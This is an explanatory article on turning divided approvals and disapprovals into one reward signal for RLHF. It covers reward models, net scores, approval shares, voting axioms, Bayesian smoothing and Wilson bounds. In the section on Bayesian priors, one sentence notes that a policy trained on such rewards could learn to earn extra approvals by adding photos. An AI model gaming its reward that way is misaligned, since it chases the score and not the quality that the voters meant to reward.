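# How to turn divided approval and disapproval into a single reward signal

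## Votes, scores and reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgments of its replies. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts to get more reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that receives 1 point while the room is within two degrees of the target temperature and 0 points otherwise. A thermometer reading is enough to calculate that reward, but no instrument measures the quality of a poem or of advice about a quarrel with a landlord. Developers therefore ask people to judge the replies and derive the reward from their judgments.

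People often disagree about a reply. Half its readers may press thumbs up and the other half thumbs down, but the training procedure still needs one number. Forums that rank posts by upvotes and downvotes face the same problem. Many rules can produce this number, and their results can differ sharply for replies that divide people.

### What a vote records

An approval or disapproval vote is one person's verdict on one reply. U is the number of approvals a reply has received (upvotes, thumbs up) and D is the number of disapprovals (downvotes, thumbs down), so 90/10 means 90 approvals and 10 disapprovals. Voters are not shown a second reply for comparison, so they have to supply a standard, though some sites suggest one. Stack Internal, a question-and-answer service for organizations, asks users to upvote posts that are useful and clear and show research effort, and to downvote posts that fall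 short. A downvote there may be about any of these three criteria, and the total does not show which.

Star ratings also concern a single item, but they record how strongly people approve or disapprove. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) describes two public policies, one on abortion and one on traffic, that each win 60% approval in a yes-or-no poll. On a finer scale, the abortion ratings could cluster at both extremes and the traffic ratings near the middle, a difference in strength of feeling that the poll doesn't record.

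The finer scale has its own problems. Raters draw the line between a 3 and a 4 in different places. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for video, cites a set of graded scores in which agreement between raters in one trial was below 0.1 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the level expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People may also ignore most of the scale. YouTube's blog post *Five Stars Dominate Ratings* reported that the overwhelming majority of its videos had five stars, because viewers rated what they loved and mostly left the rest alone. YouTube later replaced the stars with likes and dislikes, but these still left out viewers who didn't rate. A total of thumbs on a reply likewise leaves out everyone who read it and did not vote.

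In a head-to-head choice, a person sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. If ten people like both replies but all slightly prefer the first, both replies get 10/0 when voted on separately, while the first wins ten to nothing head to head. The comparison captures a small difference that the votes miss, but it doesn't record that both replies were good, and it would also produce a winner from two bad ones. Lambert stresses that the chosen reply is often not a correct answer, only a better one than the alternative shown. When the two replies are nearly equal, the choice is close to arbitrary, which adds noise to the data.

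Some interfaces let raters show how strong their preference is, for example on an eight-step scale from strongly preferring one reply to strongly preferring the other. Developers commonly reduce these ratings to a single winner before training, so the strength of the preference rarely reaches the model.

### From judgments to a reward

Reward models are usually trained on preference pairs, each made up of two replies to one prompt and a label marking the preferred one. Professional annotators produce most of the pairs behind the best-known models. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) also used pairs from forum votes, and *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) did so on a larger scale.

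Developers use the pairs to build a reward model, a model trained on human judgments to predict a score for any reply, including replies that nobody has judged. They usually start with a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number for the prompt and reply together. The starting model can be large; *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used one with 72 billion parameters.

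Annotators supply winners, though, and the reward model has to output scores. The Bradley-Terry model connects the two. Lambert derives it by giving each reply a positive strength and assuming that a judge prefers reply A to reply B with probability

strength(A) / (strength(A) + strength(B)).

A reply three times as strong as its rival therefore wins three comparisons in four. Strengths have to be positive, which is awkward for a model that can output any number, so one writes each strength as e raised to the power of a score r. Dividing top and bottom by strength(A) then gives

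P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

This is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. The probability is one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's score rises further above the other.

Training starts from scores that are more or less arbitrary and corrects them pair by pair. For each pair the procedure computes a loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the label, and then nudges the model's parameters so as to reduce it. The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the reply people actually preferred:

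| Score of preferred reply minus score of rejected reply | Probability given to the actual preference | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The loss is large when the reward model scores the rejected response far above the preferred one, but it falls very little when the preferred response is already well ahead and its lead grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes this training as logistic regression on reward differences.

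The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves every probability and loss unchanged, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. A reward of 3 does not mean "good", and a negative reward does not mean that people disapproved. This matters particularly for votes, because a thumbs-down on a single reply does have an absolute meaning, which a model fitted only to pairs cannot represent.

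A reward model can also fit its training data poorly. *OR Else* trained a small scoring layer on top of a frozen one-billion-parameter language model, using 8,000 pairs. The resulting model ranked only 60–61% of its own training pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. It was deliberately lightweight, but any reward model only approximates the judgments it was fitted to.

The last step is to train the policy, which is the language model that is to earn a high reward. The policy writes a reply to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training procedure makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from the model it started as:

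objective = average predicted reward − β × distance from the starting model.

A large β keeps the policy close to the starting model, and a small one lets it move further away to increase reward. Some procedures score a batch of replies to the same prompt and subtract the batch's average score, as Wang and colleagues do in their training. This cancels the arbitrary zero point of the reward scale, so only a reply's score relative to the others in its batch matters. One can also skip this training and have the finished system write several replies, score them all, and show the user the one with the highest score. Either way, only the reward model judges the new replies, and its score stands in for the judgment of everyone who voted.

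### Where aggregation happens

Several people's judgments have to become one number somewhere along this path, and there are three places where it can happen.

Developers can combine divided votes before creating the preference label. If six of ten annotators prefer reply A, the developer records "A preferred" and discards the vote count. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes this majority label as standard practice. A six-to-four split then gets the same label as a unanimous vote, and the loss pushes the model to score A as far above the other reply as it can.

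The second place is in fitting the reward model. The developer keeps all ten judgments and treats each as its own training example, six for A and four for B. The total loss for this pair is lowest when the model gives A a 0.6 probability of being preferred, which corresponds to a score difference of about 0.41. If nine of the ten judgments favored A, the difference would be about 2.2. The fitting has the effect of averaging the judgments without an explicit averaging step, as Kagrecha and colleagues observe about RLHF in general.

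This preserves the proportions, but *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Bradley-Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two scores. A small gap may therefore mean that everybody found the replies about equally good, or that two camps hold strong and opposite views. In practice, keeping every vote in the training data may not carry the disagreement into the scores at all. Zhang and colleagues trained some reward models on majority labels and others on every annotator's label, then tested them on 500 held-out examples from each of two datasets. Both kinds of model favored one reply about as decisively when annotators had disagreed as when they had agreed.

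Developers can also predict several scores for a reply and combine them afterward. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) fit a small set of reward functions instead of one. They choose the set so that the weighted share of functions favoring a reply matches the share of annotators who favored it. For example, if 60% of annotators preferred reply A, functions carrying about 60% of the weight should score A higher. The developer can train a separate policy on each function, then show users several answers or pick one at random by weight. A developer who wants a single reward must still combine the functions' scores, but can see how they differ when deciding how to combine them.

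### Too few votes and real disagreement

How to combine divided votes depends on why the voters disagree. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that the usual procedure assumes aggregation recovers a true signal when annotators disagree. This assumption is sound if the voters are all trying to measure the same thing and occasionally make mistakes, but much less sound if they want different things.

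A reply with 500 approvals and 500 disapprovals is as evenly split as a reply with one of each, but its votes are much stronger evidence that opinion is divided. If voters arrive at random and 90% of all potential voters would approve of a reply, its first two votes will still split evenly 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If only half would approve, the first two votes will split evenly 50% of the time. An even split between two votes is therefore weak evidence of whether a reply is popular or contested. An even split among 1,000 votes would be almost impossible if 90% of potential voters approved.

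If each reply received 100 more votes, the first reply's approval rate could end up anywhere between 1% and 99%, while the second's would stay between 45% and 55%.

The first reply has sampling uncertainty, meaning that its true share of approvals is unclear but more votes would settle it. We can wait for those votes or, until they come, rely on what is known about replies in general. More votes would only confirm the disagreement over the second reply, so somebody has to decide what reward is right when half the users approve and half object. That decision is more about values than statistics.

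Real cases often combine disagreement with uncertainty about its extent. A three-to-one vote among annotators is evidence of disagreement, but four people are far too few to tell whether the population splits 75 to 25 or 55 to 45. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) therefore recommends recording both a label's probability and the uncertainty about that probability.

There is good evidence that much of the division in human judgments is real. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) had 50 independent annotators judge how far one sentence in each pair followed from the other. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) reports that their disagreements were reproducible. In the preference data that Zhang and colleagues examined, annotators diverged on about 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, not counting cases where everyone was indifferent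 or nearly so. The most common cause was length, where some people wanted a full answer and others a short one. Vague prompts and differences in taste were also common causes.

Mistakes by the model being judged contributed to 14% of the divided cases from one dataset and 24% from the other. Annotators also make mistakes, and *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) sets aside disagreement as noise when it comes from inattention, unclear instructions or error. Extra votes do little to reduce this noise, because new voters misread unclear instructions just as the old ones did, so better instructions help more.

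### Five replies and three tests

The same five replies will serve to compare every rule:

| Reply | U/D | Votes | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5/0 | 5 | Unanimous approval from very few people |
| B | 90/10 | 100 | Broad approval on a fair number of votes |
| C | 500/500 | 1,000 | An even split among many people |
| D | 900/100 | 1,000 | Broad approval, with disapprovals mostly from one small group |
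| E | 1/1 | 2 | An even split between two people |

C is a polarizing reply that one large group approves of and another large group disapproves of. We can test a rule by checking what reward it gives C. The rule may give C a middling reward, the same as replies that nobody feels strongly about, or it may raise or lower C's reward because so many people took a side.

D has a minority objection, meaning disapproval concentrated in a group too small to change the total. The test is whether those 100 disapprovals affect the reward differently from 100 scattered ones.

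Replies A and E test how a method handles small numbers of votes. They show whether five unanimous votes are enough to rank A above B, which a hundred people judged, and whether E, with two votes, gets the same score as C, with a thousand.

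## Net score and share of approvals

The two simplest rules need only the number of approvals, U, and the number of disapprovals, D. The net score is U − D. The approval share is U / (U + D), the fraction of votes that are approvals.

| Reply | U/D | Net score | Approval share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5/0 | 5 | 1.0 |
| B | 90/10 | 80 | 0.9 |
| C | 500/500 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | 900/100 | 800 | 0.9 |
| E | 1/1 | 0 | 0.5 |

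The net score puts D far ahead and gives A, which nobody disliked, 1/160 of D's score. The share puts A on top after only five votes and ties B with D. Both rules tie C with E, and the formula that connects them shows why:

net score = (U + D) × (2 × approval share − 1).

The share never depends on the number of votes, and the net score doesn't either when approvals and disapprovals are equal, because it is then always 0. Each rule therefore gives the same reward when a thousand people are evenly divided as when two people happen to disagree. A reply with no votes also has a net score of 0, but its share is 0/0, so a developer who uses shares has to choose a default for it.

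Neither rule addresses D's minority objection. Both use only the totals, so 100 disapprovals from one small group count the same as 100 from people with nothing in common.

The formula also shows that both rules give the same ranking when every reply gets the same number of votes, because the net score is then a rescaled share. A developer who pays ten annotators to judge every reply can therefore use either rule. The rules can produce different rankings when some replies get more votes than others, as is nearly always the case on a public forum.

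### Miller's counterexamples

In the influential blog post *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, Miller (2009) told web programmers that net score and approval share are both wrong ways to put the highest-rated items at the top of a page. In his examples, net score ranks an item with 5,500 positive and 4,500 negative votes (net 1,000, 55% approval) above one with 600 positive and 400 negative (net 200, 60% approval). Approval share ranks an item with 2 positive votes and no negative ones (100%) above one with 100 positive and 1 negative (about 99%). He named Urban Dictionary as a site that used net scores and Amazon as one that used averages.

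Two approvals and no disapprovals are too few votes to give a reliable share, and Miller's remedy, a confidence bound, is meant to handle that uncertainty. Small samples don't explain the other example, in which one item has 60% approval from 1,000 votes and the other has 55% from 10,000. That gap is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The item with 55% approval is less liked per voter, but it ranks higher because the net score is a total, which can grow with the number of votes.

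Whether that is a mistake depends on what the score is for. Miller assumes it should estimate how likely a person is to approve. But a library might want to know which of two books did more for its readers last year, and count each displeased reader as cancelling out a pleased one. The book with 5,500 approvals and 4,500 disapprovals then comes out 1,000 readers ahead, and the book with 600 approvals and 400 disapprovals only 200 ahead, so the net score ranks them correctly for that purpose.

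Miller's assumption fits better when the task is to choose what the next reader sees. If approval is worth +1 and disapproval −1, one reader's expected benefit is 2p − 1, where p is the probability of approval. That gives 0.2 for the item with 60% approval and 0.1 for the item with 55%, however many people saw each. A policy usually writes for one person at a time, which is closer to this case than to the library's.

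A score may also need to reflect how votes feel to the person who receives them. In *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2014) needed such a measure to study comments on four news sites. They asked 66 paid online workers to rate, on a seven-point scale, how they would feel if their own comment received various combinations of votes. The approval share explained 92% of the variance in the average ratings, the net score 88%, and the number of approvals alone 41%. The workers saw at most 20 votes of each kind, so the experiment did not test totals like 5,500/4,500.

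### The case for adding votes up

The net score has a defense in voting theory. Felsenthal (1989), in *On combining approval with disapproval voting*, analyzed elections in which a voter may vote for each candidate, vote against, or abstain, and the candidate with the largest net total wins. Each voter thus contributes +1, −1 or 0. Alcantud and Laruelle (2016), in *Dis&approval voting*, proved that this is the only way of choosing winners from such ballots that satisfies three axioms:

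- Consistency: when two separate electorates vote on the same candidates and at least one candidate wins in both, the winners in the merged electorate are exactly those who won in both.
- Faithfulness: when there is only one voter, the candidates she approves of win. If she approves of nobody, those she is neutral about win, and if she disapproves of everybody, all the candidates tie.
- Compensation: when every candidate has as many approvals as disapprovals, all of them tie.

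Their framework also assumes anonymity, since the rule receives the number of ballots of each kind and no names.

The net score is consistent because a candidate's total in a merged electorate is the sum of the totals in its parts, so a candidate who leads in both parts must lead in the whole. Compensation determines how much a disapproval counts against an approval. Alcantud and Laruelle show this with an alternative rule, 2U − D, which satisfies consistency and faithfulness and is excluded only by compensation. Suppose there are six voters. One candidate has one approval and five abstentions, and another has three approvals and three disapprovals. The alternative rule gives them 2 and 3 points, so the second candidate wins. Their net scores are 1 and 0, so under the net score the first candidate wins.

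The theorem therefore assumes a ranking for polarizing replies instead of deriving one. Compensation requires C to tie with E and with a reply that received no votes. Alcantud and Laruelle connect this with pairing, a practice in some parliaments where two members from opposing parties agree to miss a vote together, which leaves the outcome unchanged. If all 1,000 of C's voters paired off and withdrew their votes, its net score would still be 0. If 100 of D's approvers paired off with its 100 disapprovers, D would have 800 approvals and no disapprovals. Its net score would still be 800, but its share of approvals would rise from 0.9 to 1.

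*Dilemma with approval and disapproval votes* (2019) examines a family of voting rules that share a set of basic properties. It proves that a rule can be singled out within the family by how it chooses between candidates with only neutral votes and candidates with both supporters and opponents. A rule that puts the fewest disapprovals first picks an ignored reply over C, while one that puts the most approvals first picks C. A third rule lets both win. The net score also lets both win here, but the ignored reply would lose if C gained one more approval.

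In *How to Count Thumb-Ups and Thumb-Downs*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2011) took two axioms from economics and proved that, among the scores they examined, only approval shares calculated after adding imaginary votes satisfy both.

### Which axioms suit online votes

Letting one approval cancel one disapproval is doubtful if a disapproval means more, or less, than an approval. Mathematically, grading candidates −1, 0 or 1 is the same as grading them 0, 1 or 2, since it adds one point per voter to every candidate. Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues (2017), in *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting*, tried several scales with voters during the 2012 French presidential election and found that people did not treat them as equivalent. According to Alcantud and Laruelle, voters give the lowest grade less often when it is −1 than when it is 0. Some people seem to regard −1 as harsher than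 0.

On the four sites that Cheng and colleagues studied, 82% to 95% of votes were approvals. Readers may have liked most of what they voted on, or they may have been reluctant to vote against things. The totals fit both explanations. If readers were reluctant, each disapproval probably reflects stronger feeling than a typical approval, and a net score that counts the two equally understates the objection.

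Anonymity is reasonable as long as each account belongs to a different person. Moltbook, a forum modeled on Reddit where AI agents write the posts and cast the votes, is an extreme counterexample. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) cites an investigation by the security firm Wiz, which found about 17,000 people behind the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. One person's agents can form a sizable voting bloc there, and both the net score and the share would count each agent as an independent judge.

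Macé (2015), in *Voting with Evaluations*, examines when adding up grades is justified. His key condition, separability, is that a voter who gives two candidates the same grade should not affect which of them ranks higher. The approval share violates this condition. Suppose X has 2 approvals and 1 disapproval, while Y has 60 approvals and 40 disapprovals, so X leads by 0.67 to 0.60. If a new voter disapproves of both, X drops to 0.50 and Y only to 0.59, so Y now leads. The net scores both fall by one point and keep their order.

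This argument for the net score is weaker than it looks, because Macé considers a fixed electorate in which everybody grades every candidate. All candidates then have the same number of votes, so the share and the net score rank them the same way. Alcantud and Laruelle allow abstention, but they treat a voter who stays home as neutral toward every candidate. A forum reader who never opened a reply has no opinion of it, yet the net score records the same zero for her as for someone who read it and felt neutral.

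### A reversal when communities merge

An example with two communities shows how much this matters:

| | X: votes | X: share | X: net | Y: votes | Y: share | Y: net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community 1 | 9/1 | 0.90 | 8 | 80/20 | 0.80 | 60 |
| Community 2 | 30/70 | 0.30 | −40 | 2/8 | 0.20 | −6 |
| Both together | 39/71 | 0.35 | −32 | 82/28 | 0.75 | 54 |

X has a higher share of approvals than Y in each community, but a much lower share when the votes are pooled. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happens because a reply's pooled share is an average of its community shares, weighted by how many votes each community cast on it. Community 2, which dislikes both replies, cast ten of every eleven votes on X, while the friendlier Community 1 cast ten of every eleven votes on Y.

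The consistency axiom forbids this failure, and the net score avoids it by ranking Y above X in all three rows. But it is far from clear that Y should win. In Community 1, Y's net score is higher mainly because 100 people voted on it and only 10 on X. In Community 2, where most people dislike both replies, Y loses fewer points because fewer people voted on it. If 100 people in each community had voted on each reply in the same proportions, X would have 120/80 and Y 100/100, and X would win under both rules. The net score is consistent here because it makes the same error in each community and in the pool.

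A developer who knows which community each vote came from can calculate the share of approvals in each community and average the shares, using the same weights for every reply. With equal weights, X gets 0.6 and Y gets 0.5. X also scores higher with any other weights.

The typical share of approvals differs between communities. Among comments with at least ten votes, Cheng and colleagues found that a quarter of those on CNN had 73% approval or less, while a quarter of those on the political site Breitbart had 96% or less. A comment with 90% approval would be in the bottom quarter on Breitbart but not on CNN. Cheng and colleagues therefore classed a comment as well or badly received by comparing it with others on the same site.

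### Audience size

Suppose n people see a reply, a fraction v of them vote, and a fraction p of the voters approve. On average the share will be p and the net score will be

n × v × (2p − 1).

At the same share of approvals, more votes move the net score further from zero, in whichever direction the majority leans. At 90% approval, ten votes give a net score of 8 and a thousand give 800. At 40% approval, the same numbers of votes give −2 and −200. The totals for B and D differ only in the number of voters. If ten times as many people had voted on B in the same proportions, it would have D's 900 approvals and 100 disapprovals.

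The size of an item's audience depends partly on luck. In *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, Stoddard (2015) studied Hacker News, a site for technology links where readers can upvote stories but not downvote them. He compared stories that entered the main ranking within half an hour of submission with exactly three upvotes. Because these stories had nearly the same votes and age, their starting positions depended on what else happened to be in the ranking. Those that started on the first page finished with a median of 35 upvotes, against 5 for those that started on the second, which few readers ever look at. After controlling for the time and day of submission, he found that starting on the front page added about 57 upvotes on average.

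High placement brings more engagement on Reddit too. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (Chan, Choi and colleagues, 2026) followed 10,000 posts on the site's trending feed in 2022 and 2023 and found that moving up brought posts more comments than similar posts that did not move up. The study did not measure the effect on votes in the same way, but a larger audience that comments more probably also votes more, so the votes that raise a post's position would lead to further votes.

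Vote totals still have some value. Stoddard also estimated the score each article would have received if equal numbers of people had seen it. These estimates matched the actual totals better than he had expected, and he concluded that the most popular articles on both sites were probably the best ones. But he defined "best" by votes at equal exposure, so his finding addresses the luck of placement, not whether votes track any other kind of quality. Both sites also rank all their articles together. Audience sizes would differ much more among replies from forums of very different sizes, and a reward model trained on raw net scores would have to predict the effect of those differences on scores from the text.

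### People who do not vote

The net score counts a reader who does not vote as 0, and the share of approvals leaves that reader out, so neither depends on the number of nonvoters. Suppose 20 people read one reply and 1,000 read another, and each reply gets 9 approvals and 1 disapproval. Both have a net score of 8 and a share of 0.9, though half the readers voted on the first and only 1% on the second. Dividing the net score by the number of readers distinguishes them, giving 0.4 for the first and 0.008 for the second.

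At the end of his 2009 post, Miller similarly suggests that approvals per page view may make a better "top rated" list than approvals per vote, because many people who find an item mediocre will not bother to rate it. But outsiders rarely know the number of views. Stoddard notes that five votes on an article could come from 5 viewers or from 500.

*Ranking News Items With Upvotes* (Miller, 2015) estimates a story's audience from its age, assuming that visitors return to the site at random moments. If they return every four hours on average, 39% of them have seen a story after two hours and 86% after eight. On a site with 1,000 users, 100 upvotes then mean that about 25% of viewers approved of a two-hour-old story, but only 12% approved of an eight-hour-old one. The estimate ignores the story's position on the page, which mattered a lot on Hacker News.

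Even with an exact count of viewers, somebody has to interpret why some of them didn't vote. Felsenthal concluded that no voter with a chance to decide the election would abstain on any candidate, because a vote for or against always serves her better. Alcantud and Laruelle call this controversial, citing an experiment during a French election in which people abstained when they could, perhaps because they preferred that to giving a random or false opinion. Readers of a chatbot's reply have even less reason to vote. A person who got the answer she needed may just close the window, and dividing by the number of viewers would count her against the reply.

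Missing votes distort the net score and the share of approvals most when one side votes less often than the other. Suppose 1,000 people read a reply, and 600 like it and 400 dislike it, but only 5% of those who like it vote, compared with 10% of those who dislike it. The reply gets 30 approvals and 40 disapprovals, so its net score is −10 and its share of approvals is 0.43, even though 60% of its readers liked it. A larger audience would not help, because the votes would still come in the same proportions.

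### Damping large totals

A few replies with huge audiences can dwarf everything else under the net score. Forums often deal with this by taking a logarithm. The formula that Reddit published for its "hot" ranking is, for posts with a positive net score,

hot = log₁₀(U − D) + submission time in seconds / 45,000.

The logarithm rises by 1 each time the net score grows tenfold, so going from 10 points to 100 counts the same as going from 1 to 10. Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a post with a net score of 800 ranks equally with a post that has 80 and appeared 12.5 hours later. Reddit no longer publishes the formula behind its trending feed, and Chan and colleagues think it probably also uses the rate of new comments.

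The developers of Lemmy, open-source software for running similar forums, explain in its documentation, *Ranking Algorithm*, that they use the logarithm because votes tend to snowball, so later ones should count for less. They also offer a version that divides the result by the logarithm of two plus the number of active users in the community. This partly adjusts for audience size, but it treats every post in a community as having the same audience.

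Taking base-10 logarithms of the net scores of D, B and A turns 800, 80 and 5 into 2.9, 1.9 and 0.7. The logarithm of 0 is undefined, so Reddit's formula has a special case that gives C and E a vote term of 0, the same as a post with a net score of 1.

The logarithm hardly changes the order of the replies, so it doesn't help someone who only sorts by votes. It matters when the score is combined with something else, such as age, or averaged over many replies, as in training a policy. If one policy's ten replies each earn a net score of 80, and another policy earns 800 once and 0 nine times, both average 80. Taking logarithms strongly favors the steady policy, which then averages 1.9, compared with 0.29 for the other.

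Damping does not turn a total into a share, however. In Miller's example the net scores of 200 and 1,000 become 2.3 and 3.0, and the item with 55% approval still wins. Miller (2015), in *Deriving the Reddit Formula*, traced this to a missing term. He assumed that a reader gains 1 from a new story she likes, loses 1 from a new story she dislikes, and gets nothing from one she has already seen. The expected benefit of showing a story is then

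(U − D) / (U + D + 2) × probability that the reader has not seen it,

where the 2 comes from one imaginary approval and one imaginary disapproval. The logarithm of this expression matches Reddit's formula for readers who return every 5.43 hours on average, except that Reddit does not divide by the number of votes. With the division, and with stories of equal age, 600/400 scores about 0.20 and 5,500/4,500 about 0.10, so the better-liked item wins.

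Miller proposed adding the missing term but did not urge Reddit to switch. His model gives every liked story the same value, so a story readers loved would sink as quickly as one they mildly enjoyed.

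## Correcting for few votes: priors and confidence bounds

Five unanimous votes are weak evidence. If 70% of potential voters would approve of a reply, there is a 17% chance that its first five voters will all approve, giving it an approval share of 1.0, like A's. One common correction adds imaginary votes to the real ones before calculating the share, as Miller did when he rederived Reddit's formula. The other replaces the share with the lower end of a confidence interval. Both make a large difference to replies with a handful of votes and almost none to replies with thousands.

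### Imaginary votes

Let p be a reply's true approval share, the fraction of all potential voters who would approve of it. Before anybody votes we don't know p, but some values are more plausible than others. A Beta distribution expresses this with two parameters, a and b. The plausibility of each value of p is proportional to

p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1).

This starting belief is the prior. If each voter independently approves with probability p, a given sequence of U approvals and D disapprovals has probability p^U × (1 − p)^D. Bayes' theorem combines the two by multiplication:

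p^(U+a−1) × (1 − p)^(D+b−1).

The product is another Beta distribution, with U + a in place of a and D + b in place of b. The mean of a Beta distribution is its first parameter divided by the sum of both, so the expected value of p after the vote is

smoothed share = (U + a) / (U + D + a + b).

The prior has the same effect as adding *a* approvals and *b* disapprovals to the real votes. *How not to sort by a complicated frequentist formula*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends this score in reply to Miller's 2009 post. The same formula works for votes between two replies, where U is the number of votes for one and D is the number for the other.

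A reply with no votes scores a / (a + b), the prior's mean. The larger the sum a + b, the more real votes it takes to move the score away from that mean. With ten imaginary votes and ten real ones, the smoothed share is halfway between the prior's mean and the reply's own share.

Setting a = b = 1 makes every value of p equally plausible and starts each reply at 50%. That is a poor guess for many sites. Where most votes are approvals, as on the news sites that Cheng and colleagues studied, a comment starting at 50% would begin well below the average. The LessWrong post instead sets a / (a + b) to the proportion of approvals among all votes on the site, and bases a + b on how much items differ. If true shares have mean m and variance v across the site, the matching Beta distribution has

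a + b = m(1 − m)/v − 1.

A mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1 give 15 imaginary votes, 12 of them approvals. A standard deviation of 0.2 gives only 3, because the site average is a weak guide to any one reply when replies vary a lot.

Observed shares vary more than true ones because chance has a larger effect on replies with few votes. Calculating v directly from the observed shares would therefore make the prior too weak. The post suggests fitting the prior to the whole voting record by maximum likelihood, which accounts for the chance variation. The site-wide proportion of approvals can also be misleading, because replies with many votes dominate it. If well-liked replies attract more votes, the proportion will be higher than the typical reply's share.

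A prior can also use facts about the item. Miller (2012), in *Bayesian Average Ratings*, suggests giving an item three extra approvals if it has a photo, or basing its prior on its creator's record. This may be sensible for a website, but in training data the added approvals become part of the reward, and a policy could learn to earn them by adding photos.

The choice of prior makes a big difference to A and E:

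| Reply | U/D | Approval share | Smoothed, a = 1, b = 1 | Smoothed, a = 8, b = 2 | Smoothed, a = 9, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5/0 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| B | 90/10 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| C | 500/500 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| D | 900/100 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| E | 1/1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

A drops behind B and D under the first two priors but leads under the third. If the average reply has 90% approval, five approvals out of five suggest that a reply is slightly better than average. C and E still tie when the prior's mean is 50%. With the other priors, E scores much higher than C, because a thousand votes are enough to show that C is worse than average, while E has only two votes, too few to show the same.

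### Wilson's lower bound

Miller recommended a different score in 2009, taken from a 1927 paper by the statistician Edwin B. Wilson. It uses four quantities:

- n = U + D, the number of votes
- p̂ = U/n, the observed approval share
- p, the true approval share
- z, the width of the margin in standard errors. In a normal distribution, 95% of cases fall within 1.96 standard errors of the mean, with 2.5% beyond each end.

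If the n voters are an independent random sample, p̂ has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For large n, p̂ is approximately normally distributed, so it falls within 1.96 standard errors of p in about 95% of samples.

We don't know p, and a common shortcut is to put p̂ in its place in the standard error. This fails badly for A. With p̂ = 1 the standard error is 0, as if five votes had proved that everybody approves. Wilson kept the unknown p and solved for it. At the edge of the margin,

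(p̂ − p)² = z² × p(1 − p)/n.

Multiplying out and collecting the powers of p gives a quadratic equation:

(1 + z²/n)p² − (2p̂ + z²/n)p + p̂² = 0.

Its two solutions are the ends of the interval, and the smaller one is the score:

Wilson lower bound = [p̂ + z²/(2n) − z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

For A the square root shrinks to z/(2n), the numerator comes to exactly 1, and the bound is 1 / (1 + 3.84/5) = 0.57. With z = 1.96, the five replies have these intervals:

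| Reply | U/D | Approval share | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5/0 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| B | 90/10 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| C | 500/500 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| D | 900/100 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| E | 1/1 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

The lower bound ranks them D, B, A, C, E. A unanimous reply would need 19 votes to overtake B and 29 to overtake D.

The 95% is only a rough figure for small samples, because the normal approximation is less accurate there. If p were 0.57, five approvals in a row would happen about 6% of the time, not 2.5%. Exact binomial probabilities would put A's lower bound at 0.48.

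C and E both have 50% approval, but C scores 0.47 and E only 0.09. C's score is 0.03 below its approval rate because it has a thousand votes, while E's is 0.41 below because it has two. The bound therefore penalizes items for having few votes, not for dividing voters. C also outranks a reply with three approvals and no disapprovals, which scores 0.44. Miller's code gives 0 to an item with no votes, the same score as an item with a thousand disapprovals and no approvals. An item with 10 approvals and 990 disapprovals scores slightly higher than either.

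As with the net score, D's minority objection makes no difference to the bound or the smoothed share.

For star ratings, Miller (2014), in *Ranking Items With Star Ratings*, derives a similar lower bound on the average, with a margin that depends on how spread out the ratings are. If two items each have 100 ratings averaging three stars, but one has only threes and the other has half ones and half fives, his formula with z = 1.65 gives the first 2.95 and the second 2.68. This penalty for dividing people nearly disappears when there are many votes. With 10,000 ratings split the same way, the second item would score 2.97. Miller calculates that polarized ratings need roughly twice as many votes as evenly spread ones to estimate the average equally precisely.

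### Reddit's "best" order

Mike Schiraldi of Reddit wrote to Stack Overflow about the method in February 2009, the month Miller published it. Reddit adopted it after about six months of testing, according to Stack Overflow's *Alternate Sorting Orders*. The problem it addressed was that the earliest comments in a thread tended to stay at the top because they had the most time to collect votes. Randall Munroe, the xkcd cartoonist, explained the new "best" order in a guest post for Reddit.

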